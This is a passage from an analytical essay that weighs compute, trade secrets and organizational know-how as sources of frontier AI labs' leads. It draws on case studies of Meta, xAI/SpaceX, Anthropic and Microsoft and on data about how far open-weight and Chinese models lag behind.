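In the MIT data, C is about 5,000 at the frontier and E is 7.5 for shared progress, so compute's share is 81 percent. With the 200-fold growth in compute since GPT-4, it is 72 percent. For a lab that doubles the compute in its training runs while its efficiency rises sixfold, the share is only 28 percent. Kaplan may be describing a lab of this kind, while Mertens and colleagues describe a period in which developers made their models vastly larger.

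The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute that such models use while answering. When these models are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but is still the largest factor. The exclusion matters more now than it did when the data ended in March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before.

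Reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining seem to account for about half of recent progress among open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Capability among these models still rose at 52 percent of the rate for the best open models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models.

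Some improvements also can't be assigned to compute or algorithms alone. Davidson gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a network design that uses only part of the model for each token. In his example, the design raises efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵, so most of the gain requires both the method and the large run. Mertens and colleagues tested for this kind of interaction by letting β change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the increase was real, about 0.6 of the 2.9 log-odds that they credit to compute came from methods that made compute more useful.

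Finally, more compute can lead to better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. That link is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it fits how labs work. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

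A lab can therefore keep its training runs small while using far more compute overall. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending went to serving customers. But if the rest bought many more experiments than a rival could afford, Anthropic could have better algorithms without having better routines. In the MIT study, this would appear as a developer effect.

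### When a developer's efficiency changes

The labs' rates of progress have sometimes changed abruptly, whereas a lasting trait of a firm should change slowly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The simplest explanation may be that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both labs the same boost, but Anthropic got it later. OpenAI led for a while after its acceleration, and Anthropic overtook it after speeding up too. A fixed developer effect would hide both the difference in timing and the change in which lab led.

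OpenAI's pretraining changed even more sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the company's figures for 13 models tested on its own code. Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Capability scores accelerated much less, so overall progress did not speed up sevenfold.

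One possible reason is that OpenAI had been doing badly before. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, one of the richest labs had the chips and the researchers but could not use them to complete a successful large training run, which is what we would expect if it lacked some know-how. But it then improved very quickly, and finding and fixing a few technical faults would explain that at least as well as building new routines, which usually takes longer.

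## Companies that had chips, money and hired talent

Mertens and colleagues' regression can't separate the effect of know-how from that of unmeasured inputs. Four companies offer a more direct test, because each gained or lost something a lead might depend on. Meta hired researchers from the leading labs, mostly one at a time. SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's fast-growing lab, which lost many of its key staff. A team left OpenAI together to found Anthropic. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. We can treat these cases as natural experiments, events that change a company's circumstances roughly as an experimenter might, although other things changed at the same time.

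### Meta

Meta was a strong developer before it fell behind. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), two of its Llama 3 models were the best open models when they came out. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure. Meta later admitted that it had raised its published scores by testing special versions of Llama 4 that it never released, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Independent scores are therefore a better guide to Meta's progress than its own.

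In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the end of the month it had hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI, with a few from Anthropic and Google. Some pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Later recruits included several founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines and three people from the team that built up OpenAI's computing capacity. Kan and colleagues report that one of those three soon left because of cultural problems in Meta's infrastructure department.

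Meta had plenty of chips and data too. Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic, although recommendations and advertising would use much of it. In May 2026, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write reinforcement learning tasks full-time. For comparison, experts working through Mercor, a leading seller of such tasks, logged 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time workers.

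The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. It scored 52 on an index of many benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Muse Spark, but it was unremarkable at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete long tasks. Kan and colleagues were less impressed, because two open-weight models released around the same time beat it on most benchmarks.

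Part of the jump probably came from an idea that was no longer secret, since Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. OpenAI had released o1 in September 2024 and other labs had followed within months, but Meta took 19 months. Its researchers must have known about the idea for nearly all of that time. Either Meta, like Toyota's competitors, couldn't quickly turn what it knew into a good product, or its managers had other priorities.

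Meta said that its rebuilt training system needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same capability. But the two models came out a year apart, and the whole field was improving. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a tenfold gain is 10/6, or about 1.7, times what Meta needed to keep pace, which closes about 3.4 months of a gap by the earlier formula. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, Ho's later best guess, the same gain only kept Meta level with the field. In that case, most of its catching up must have come from larger training runs, reinforcement learning or gains beyond the tenfold minimum that Meta claimed.

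### How long Meta took to catch up

Meta released new models quickly after April, and the gap on the index narrowed. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and the September scores from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the scores for Muse Wonder Full on the day after its launch. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so the gaps are easier to compare than the scores, though still only roughly.

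| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Meta's score | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Late October and November, harder index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 | 14 |

In September, a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that Meta had released only to partners scored 62, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had taken first place on 9 June. Meta therefore reached that level about 12 weeks after Anthropic, which had released two stronger models by then. In February, before Muse Spark, Meta's best public model had been more than 19 months behind the frontier.

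In October, Wang called the Muse Wonder models "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index that gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI made the five best models, and the next best, from Google, scored 50. Muse Wonder Full had the best result on one component, a test of work with documents, but its overall score can't have been above 50. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*).

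Meta's older model did much worse on the new index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* gives it 36, level with Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models. Anthropic had released a stronger leading model since September, but that is probably not the whole explanation. On the older index, several companies were close together on tasks that had become fairly easy or that developers could prepare for. Other followers fell back too. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 60 in September, one point below Muse Spark 1.3, but only 32 on the new index.

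Meta acknowledges that preparing models for familiar tasks is a problem. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares each model's results on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training with those on other tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict, which Meta attributes to starting from a larger and stronger model. If Meta is right, a company can buy part of the missing general ability with more pretraining compute.

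Meta's results on cost are also mixed. Its standard Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task on the harder index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at $1.27 per task. But Meta's small Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. These figures depend on each company's prices as well as its efficiency.

On the older index, Meta took ten months from the Scale deal to release a model just behind the leaders and about 15 or 16 months to nearly match them. Meta counts 14 months from the start of its overhaul to Muse Wonder. On the harder index, it still hadn't matched the leaders after 16 months. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind in both its models and how it developed them (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026).

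If leads rested on discrete secrets, Meta should have caught up with the first model it trained after hiring well-informed researchers. A training run takes about three months, so ten months looks slow, but Meta was also replacing its training system. The recruits may have brought the secrets in June 2025, and Meta may have needed the rest of the time to write new code. In that case, secrets are of limited use without a working system. If know-how instead belonged to the firm and took many years to build, Meta should not have caught up so fast. The gradual improvement fits fairly well with explanations based on individual skill or on a team learning to work together.

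All of these readings are less certain because developers that hadn't copied Meta's hiring drive caught up at the same time. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored at least 51. Within six weeks, four more companies did, including China's Z AI and Moonshot, and Moonshot's model scored six points more than Meta's. Whatever helped all four, such as better reinforcement learning or the ability to learn from the leaders' models, may also explain much of Meta's progress. Meta also had extra chips, 3,000 engineers writing tasks and an unusually weak model to improve on, so we can't attribute the recovery to its recruits alone.

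### SpaceX and xAI

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty-eight months later, in July 2025, its Grok 4 went to the top of the same index, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, as Scientific American reported. xAI had no long-established routines, and its founders had not all worked together before, so its success counts against the idea that a lab needs many years to build know-how. It did have a huge number of chips, and it could start using them unusually quickly because it built its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in less than four months.

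Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in early 2026, and by then the lab was losing people. Huxiu's *合计700亿美元* (2026), which draws on company filings, Reuters and the technology publication The Information, reports that eight co-founders had left and that the pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year. The lab's coding project had at least four heads within a few months, and the lab lost two to three weeks of work when an employee moving files accidentally deleted important training data. Musk hoped to bring in the French lab Mistral for pretraining, but the talks broke down.

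The lab also found it difficult to train on Colossus 1 because it had filled the site with several generations of Nvidia chips, and it moved the work to a newer site, Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that network delays also caused problems when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other sites more than 10 miles away.

Mixed chips slow training because the chips usually have to finish each step together. Suppose half of a site's chips are twice as fast as the rest and every chip gets the same amount of work. The fast chips then spend half their time waiting, and the site does only two-thirds of the work it could. Good engineers can reduce the loss by giving the faster chips more work. Distance alone can be overcome too, since Meta designed its Prometheus cluster to include a campus 75 to 80 kilometres from the others.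 The trouble at Colossus 1 could therefore reflect missing know-how, but it could equally be the result of building very fast and buying whatever chips were available.

After the departures, xAI's models at first gained ground, though they should have fallen behind if individual skill or teamwork explained the company's early success. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, scored 54, up 16 points from Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6, released in August, a score of 61, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's.

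One reason may be that a model's weights outlast the team that trained them. Grok 4.5 was three times as large as its predecessor, and pretraining may have begun while more of the old staff were still there. SpaceX could then improve the model through post-training with outside help. In April it had let Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, use its computers, and it later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Musk planned for Cursor to supply the post-training skills that the lab lacked. Grok 4.5, which was especially good at coding, came out less than three months after the April agreement. This fits the idea that a whole team can bring its know-how with it, but Cursor also had valuable user data, and xAI had trained its coding model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude.

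The next model, Grok 4.7, was disappointing. Musk had predicted that it would beat every existing model after more training on SpaceX's own data. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* scores it at 35, apparently on the harder index, 23 points below the October leader and one point below Claude Haiku 5.5. The fall looks like a delayed effect of the departures, but the change of index could account for much of it, as it did for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A model SpaceX pretrained from scratch with its new staff would be a better test.

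### What renting chips to a rival implies

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for most of the capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. The next month, Huxiu reports, SpaceX disclosed in a regulatory filing that Google would pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 processors and other equipment. Those prices work out to roughly $7.80 and $11.50 per processor per hour. By November, Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Google was paying less than the filing stated, perhaps because the contract reduces the fee if SpaceX delivers fewer processors.

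A company that wants to build the best AI model would not normally give a competitor its chips. The simplest explanation is that the chips are worth more to the competitor. If an hour on one processor is worth v_S to SpaceX and v_A to Anthropic, and the rent is p, both companies gain from the deal only when

v_S < p < v_A

We can therefore infer from the rent that Anthropic expects to earn more from these processors than SpaceX does, at least over the length of the contract. Musk seems to agree. He briefly renamed an internal chat group to say that the company should sell computing power because its own products weren't competitive enough, and he told technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on benchmarks.

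To see whether the difference comes from research skill, we can split the value of an hour into two parts:

v = q · m

Here q is the amount of useful work a company gets from the processor and m is what it earns from each unit of work. Suppose both companies get 10 units of work an hour. Anthropic has customers waiting and earns $1.20 per unit, while SpaceX already has enough chips for its own customers and could earn only $0.50 per extra unit. An hour is worth $12 to Anthropic and $5 to SpaceX, so both gain if Anthropic rents the processor for $8 an hour, even though their engineers are equally good. If both instead earned $1 per unit but Anthropic got 12 units an hour from the processor and SpaceX got five, the values and the rent would be the same, so we can't tell from the rent alone whether the companies differ in q or in m.

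The known details of the deals suggest that demand was important. Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 as extra capacity for Claude, its chatbot. A company can serve customers on mixed chips much more easily than it can train on them, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. The site may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic simply because Anthropic had a use for it that did not require every chip to work in step. Anthropic's demand for compute was also growing very fast. At the original rent, SpaceX would have received $3.75 billion of the nearly $10 billion in third-quarter spending given in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At November's $3.1 billion a month, a quarter's rent would be $9.3 billion.

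SpaceX also had reasons to prefer cash. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its AI division had caused a large loss in the first quarter. Renting out chips brings in money immediately, while a better model might bring in more later or none. Musk called the Anthropic deal short-term and said he might need the computing power back.

But demand isn't entirely separate from research skill, because customers may choose Claude over Grok for its quality. The deals also grew after May. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* that rent from Anthropic and Google now provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue. If SpaceX had only wanted to use an awkward site until it could improve it, we would not expect it to more than double its sales to Anthropic. SpaceX has also cut back some of its own AI work, including its image and video generation team. So the rental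 is reasonable evidence that SpaceX's AI business is weaker than Anthropic's, but poor evidence about whether its researchers get less from each chip.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Several had worked together for years, so they are a good example of a team that keeps its working relationships when it moves to a new company. They could not take OpenAI's chips, its code or most of its staff.

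By December 2021, Anthropic had published research on its own 52-billion-parameter model, which was somewhat under a third the size of GPT-3. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. The new company was therefore training useful chatbots within about 18 months of its founding. This fits all the views except the idea that firm-level know-how takes many years to rebuild.

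Catching up with OpenAI took longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that GPT-4 was the best model on its capability index for roughly a year after its release, so Anthropic needed about three years from its founding to match its founders' old employer. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at about the same time as Anthropic finished the first Claude. The gap between the two models therefore reflected what the companies could do at the time rather than when they chose to release them.

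This delay is not strong evidence against the secrets view, because the two companies had unequal resources. Anthropic raised about $700 million in its first year and a half, while OpenAI could use a large supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it. Anthropic might have been nearly as efficient as OpenAI and still have trained a weaker model because it had fewer chips. The founders' secrets were also up to two years old by the time OpenAI finished GPT-4.

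OpenAI's record after the group left is more informative. If its lead had depended mainly on their skills, it should have slowed down. Instead it produced GPT-4, which held the lead longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months. Evidently OpenAI could replace the people it lost, as the car plant did with its new shift, or it had enough good people left. This supports the view that its lead came from either secrets, which a company still has after someone leaves, or know-how in the firm. We don't know how much further ahead OpenAI would have been if the group had stayed.

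xAI's record suggests that a team can catch up without a shared history. Its founders came from several places, yet it reached first place on an index in 28 months, somewhat less than the three years Anthropic needed to catch GPT-4. xAI started later, when researchers knew more about how to train large models, and it soon had far more chips than Anthropic had at the same age. Anthropic may have been better at staying near the front. Its Claude models led the index through the summer of 2026 and again in October, and by then most of xAI's founders had left.

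### Microsoft

Microsoft came closest to obtaining a leader's secrets legally. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and later gained broad rights to its intellectual property. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It kept rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft also had money, some of the world's largest data centres and its own research division. In 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection.

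Microsoft's own models were much weaker than OpenAI's. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first large general-purpose model trained entirely in-house, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On a public leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous answers, the model debuted in 13th place for text, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. In July 2026, Microsoft was not among the six companies with a model above 50 on the index, although Google wasn't either. Kan and colleagues say in passing that Microsoft had failed to make effective use of its access to OpenAI's technology, but they give no evidence.

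Even with this access, Microsoft did not match OpenAI soon after it decided to, as it should have if a lead consisted of information that anyone could use. This is consistent with a lead that depends on know-how that documents don't convey. A licence gives a company the right to use a method, but the engineers who developed it may have little reason to explain its pitfalls to a partner that is also a competitor. GM had a similar problem when it moved Toyota's tools to plants where nobody knew how to use them.

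But Microsoft may not have tried very hard until recently. It could already sell OpenAI's best models to its own customers, so spending billions on a second set would have brought it little. Its contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the 2025 agreement, and Suleyman has said that there was a limit on the size of the models it could train. MAI-1-preview used far fewer chips than the largest training runs of its time. Microsoft's results are therefore weak evidence about whether it could have trained a frontier model.

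Microsoft's small Phi models, which looked very efficient in Mertens and colleagues' data, are a partial exception, although much of that efficiency came from text produced by larger models. So Microsoft could do good work on models when it had a commercial reason and permission. The fairest test of Microsoft would begin after October 2025, and a year is a short time to build a frontier lab. Meta, with fewer restrictions and a larger hiring drive, was still behind after 16 months.

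### The cases against the predictions

The table compares what happened with what we would expect under each view. Several cells depend on judgement, especially where the companies' chip supply also changed.

| Case | Result | Easiest to explain if know-how lies in | Hardest to explain if know-how lies in | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta hires researchers from several labs | Close behind after 10 months, near parity after 15 or 16 on the older index, well behind on the harder one | Individuals, or teams that form within a year | A few secrets, or routines that take many years to build | More chips and data, and progress that other followers shared |
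| SpaceX loses founders and pretraining staff | Strong models for a few months, then a weak one | Teams, with a delay because the weights remain | A few secrets, if the decline is real | Help from Cursor, and a change of index |
| A team leaves OpenAI to found Anthropic | Good models in about 18 months, but three years to match GPT-4 | Teams for Anthropic's fast start, and the firm for OpenAI's continued lead | Individuals, because OpenAI did not slow down | OpenAI had far more compute |
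| Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology | Much weaker models of its own | The firm as a whole | A few secrets | The contract and a lack of commercial reason to compete |

The idea that leading labs owe their advantage to a few secrets fits these cases worst, since it is hard to reconcile with Meta's slow start and Microsoft's weak models. None of the cases rules it out, because each also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Know-how that takes many years to build also fits poorly, because xAI and Meta got close to the front within a little over two years. Know-how that a well-funded company can build in one to three years fits best, but compute could produce the same timing if companies need that long to buy chips and build data centres.

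Four cases can prove little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each result is 1.5 times as likely if leads rest mostly on know-how as if they rest mostly on secrets. If the cases were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of know-how by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and someone who began with even odds would end up about 84 percent confident. But the cases overlap, since Microsoft supplied OpenAI's chips, Anthropic rents SpaceX's, and Meta recruited from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the four count as only two independent cases, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the same person ends up 69 percent confident. The 1.5 is itself a guess, and anyone who thinks chips explain most of what happened should use a number much closer to 1.

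## How long such a lead can last

A lab has to keep spending to stay ahead, because part of its know-how goes out of date every year. The faster that happens, the less its past spending protects it. In the stock formula from earlier, a leader that spends I every year eventually reaches a steady stock of I/δ, where δ is the share it loses each year. From then on, all its spending goes into replacing losses. An entrant that starts with nothing and spends the same amount will, after t years, have a fraction

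1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ

of the leader's stock.

| Share lost each year, δ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 14.2 |
| 39% | 39% | 77% | 92% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 3.3 |
| 83% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.3 |

An entrant can match know-how sooner when it depreciates faster. At 15 percent a year, the rate Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou used for organization capital, a leader keeps much of its advantage for a decade, but at 50 percent the entrant is close behind after three years. An entrant that spends twice as much as the leader catches up in 4.3 years at the 15 percent rate and in one year at the 50 percent rate. Catching up would take somewhat longer if hurrying is wasteful, as Dierickx and Cool argue.

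This calculation assumes that the leader's spending is constant, but AI labs' spending is growing fast. If both companies' spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute roughly has, most of the leader's stock comes from its latest year. An entrant that matches the leader's current spending then has 79 percent of its stock after one year and 95 percent after two, even if δ is only 15 percent. An early start gives little advantage in such a market, but the entrant has to find an enormous amount of money at once.

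### How fast know-how fades

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) measured the loss of know-how at Lockheed during production of its L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each plane fell as the company gained experience, but rose again when Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, even though the total number built was still growing. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its production experience each year. Experience with one version of the plane also carried over only partly to the next.

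Companies may forget when they lay people off, because those people take their skills with them. But Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found rapid forgetting in American shipyards during the Second World War that they could not explain by hiring and firing. People may also lose skills they don't practise. A company that builds its know-how into tools or code, as the car plant with the new shift did, may forget more slowly than one that assembles aircraft largely by hand.

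No one has estimated δ for an AI lab. If compute efficiency grows sixfold a year, a lab that stops improving its training recipe will after a year need six times as much compute as a lab that kept pace, so by that measure its recipe has lost 83 percent of its value. This probably overstates how fast a lab's know-how loses value, because new recipes build on old ones and some skills, such as finding the fault in a failing training run, remain useful when the recipe changes.

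Suppose that half of a leader's know-how loses 83 percent of its value each year and the other half loses 15 percent. An entrant that matches the leader's spending catches up quickly at first and then slowly, with know-how worth 49 percent of the leader's after one year, 69 percent after three and 78 percent after five. Meta's record looks a little like this, since it nearly matched the leaders on an older index after 15 or 16 months but was still well behind on a harder one.

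### When new technology makes old skills less useful

Know-how can also lose value suddenly. *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (Tushman and Anderson, 1986) studied American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers from the beginning of each industry until 1980. It called a major advance competence-enhancing if it built on the skills firms already had, and competence-destroying if it required new ones. The rotary kiln, for example, made much of cement makers' knowledge of upright kilns useless, while later, longer rotary kilns built on what they had learned since. Established firms introduced most competence-enhancing advances, and newcomers introduced most competence-destroying ones.

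A leader can lose its position even if most of its skills remain useful. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examined makers of the machines that align circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Several successive generations of these machines used similar components but fitted them together differently, and the leader in one generation rarely led the next. Kasper Instruments had led with a machine that pressed the pattern against the wafer. The next generation left a tiny gap between the two, which changed how accurately the other parts had to work. Kasper's engineers inspected Canon's successful version and dismissed it as a copy of their own, because experience had taught them to ignore some details that now mattered.

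Such a change helps an entrant catch up. If δ is 15 percent, an entrant that matches the leader's spending has 39 percent of the leader's stock after three years and would normally have 48 percent after four. If a new technology makes half of each company's know-how useless at the end of the third year, the entrant instead has 55 percent after four years, because know-how from the fourth year's equal spending makes up a larger share of each company's total.

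Reasoning models are the best recent test. They required reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, and followers got closer for a time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out in January 2025, about as long as o1 had been available. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

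But the leaders' old skills were still useful after the change. OpenAI, already a leader, introduced reasoning models, and Google and Anthropic stayed near the front. Labs still needed a good pretrained model to start from. In Tushman and Anderson's terms, reasoning models were mostly competence-enhancing.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a lab can learn a new method long before it can use it well. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reported hearsay that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Yet Anthropic's progress sped up more than a year later than OpenAI's. If reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, Anthropic may have understood the idea almost immediately but needed another year to build the tasks, software and computing capacity to benefit fully from it.

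### How often the lead has changed

In 2022, Google arguably had the strongest language model, PaLM, until OpenAI trained GPT-4. GPT-4's lead lasted about a year, and leads since then have been much shorter. The table shows each new leader from August 2025 to April 2026, based on Epoch AI's capability scores.

| Release date | New leader | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
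| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The lead passed between the two companies four times in three and a half months. Google held it for 23 days and later for 14. Many of the score differences are too small to mean much. For example, the uncertainty range for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 154.4 to 164.9, which includes the score of the model that replaced it in the lead.

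Release dates alone can make the lead change hands. Suppose two labs with equal know-how each release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. Each new model will take first place and lose it two months later. Being first in a given week is therefore weak evidence of greater organizational capital.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken turns in first place on these indexes since GPT-4, and xAI held it briefly in July 2025. Organizational capital could explain why these labs stay near the front while their order changes, much as a factory can be permanently better than average and still have good and bad years. Compute could also explain this, because these companies had far more of it than most of their competitors.

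### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models have not moved in one direction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The newest figures come from Raschka, who counted back from the day each open model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model had matched its score.

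By that measure, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. If a new open leader came out every 90 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days. Measuring the lag only on release day therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

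The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months behind the Chinese company Moonshot. Chinese models as a group have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Tang Jie, chief executive of Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap may be widening, as Ho notes in his Epoch AI essay.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Estimates of past gaps also differ. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, while SemiAnalysis treats it as the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

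The gap can also be measured by hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

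The gap may have changed since then. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. The tests differ, so the two estimates don't establish a trend.

All these gaps are backward-looking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also allows a forward-looking estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. Closed models had been doubling this length every 5.5 months, so they had been at the open model's level 4.4 months earlier. Open models were doubling it every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would reach the closed model's current level in 3.1 months. If both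 trends continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months, so either the trends are too uncertain to extrapolate or open developers are doing much better than most other measures suggest.

### What unreleased models may hide

Public scores show when a lab released a model, not when it had one. If the leader keeps a model private for longer than its rival does, then

true gap = measured gap + leader's delay − rival's delay

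If a lab looks three months ahead but keeps its models for four months before release, while its rival keeps them for one, its real lead is six months. Such delays are realistic, since OpenAI's were seven months for GPT-4 and ten for the method behind o1.

Release delays could grow. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two labs thought their strongest internal models were too powerful to release safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources but gives no scores, so we can't calculate how much further ahead the labs are. Rivals may also have private models, but a developer of open models has less reason to wait, especially if it builds its reputation by releasing them.

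### How followers keep up with less compute

Followers with much less compute have stayed within months of the leaders, which seems to count against any durable lead. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho considers three ways they might do this: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, or learning from the leaders' models. A method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. One that doubles everyone's efficiency, for example, leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

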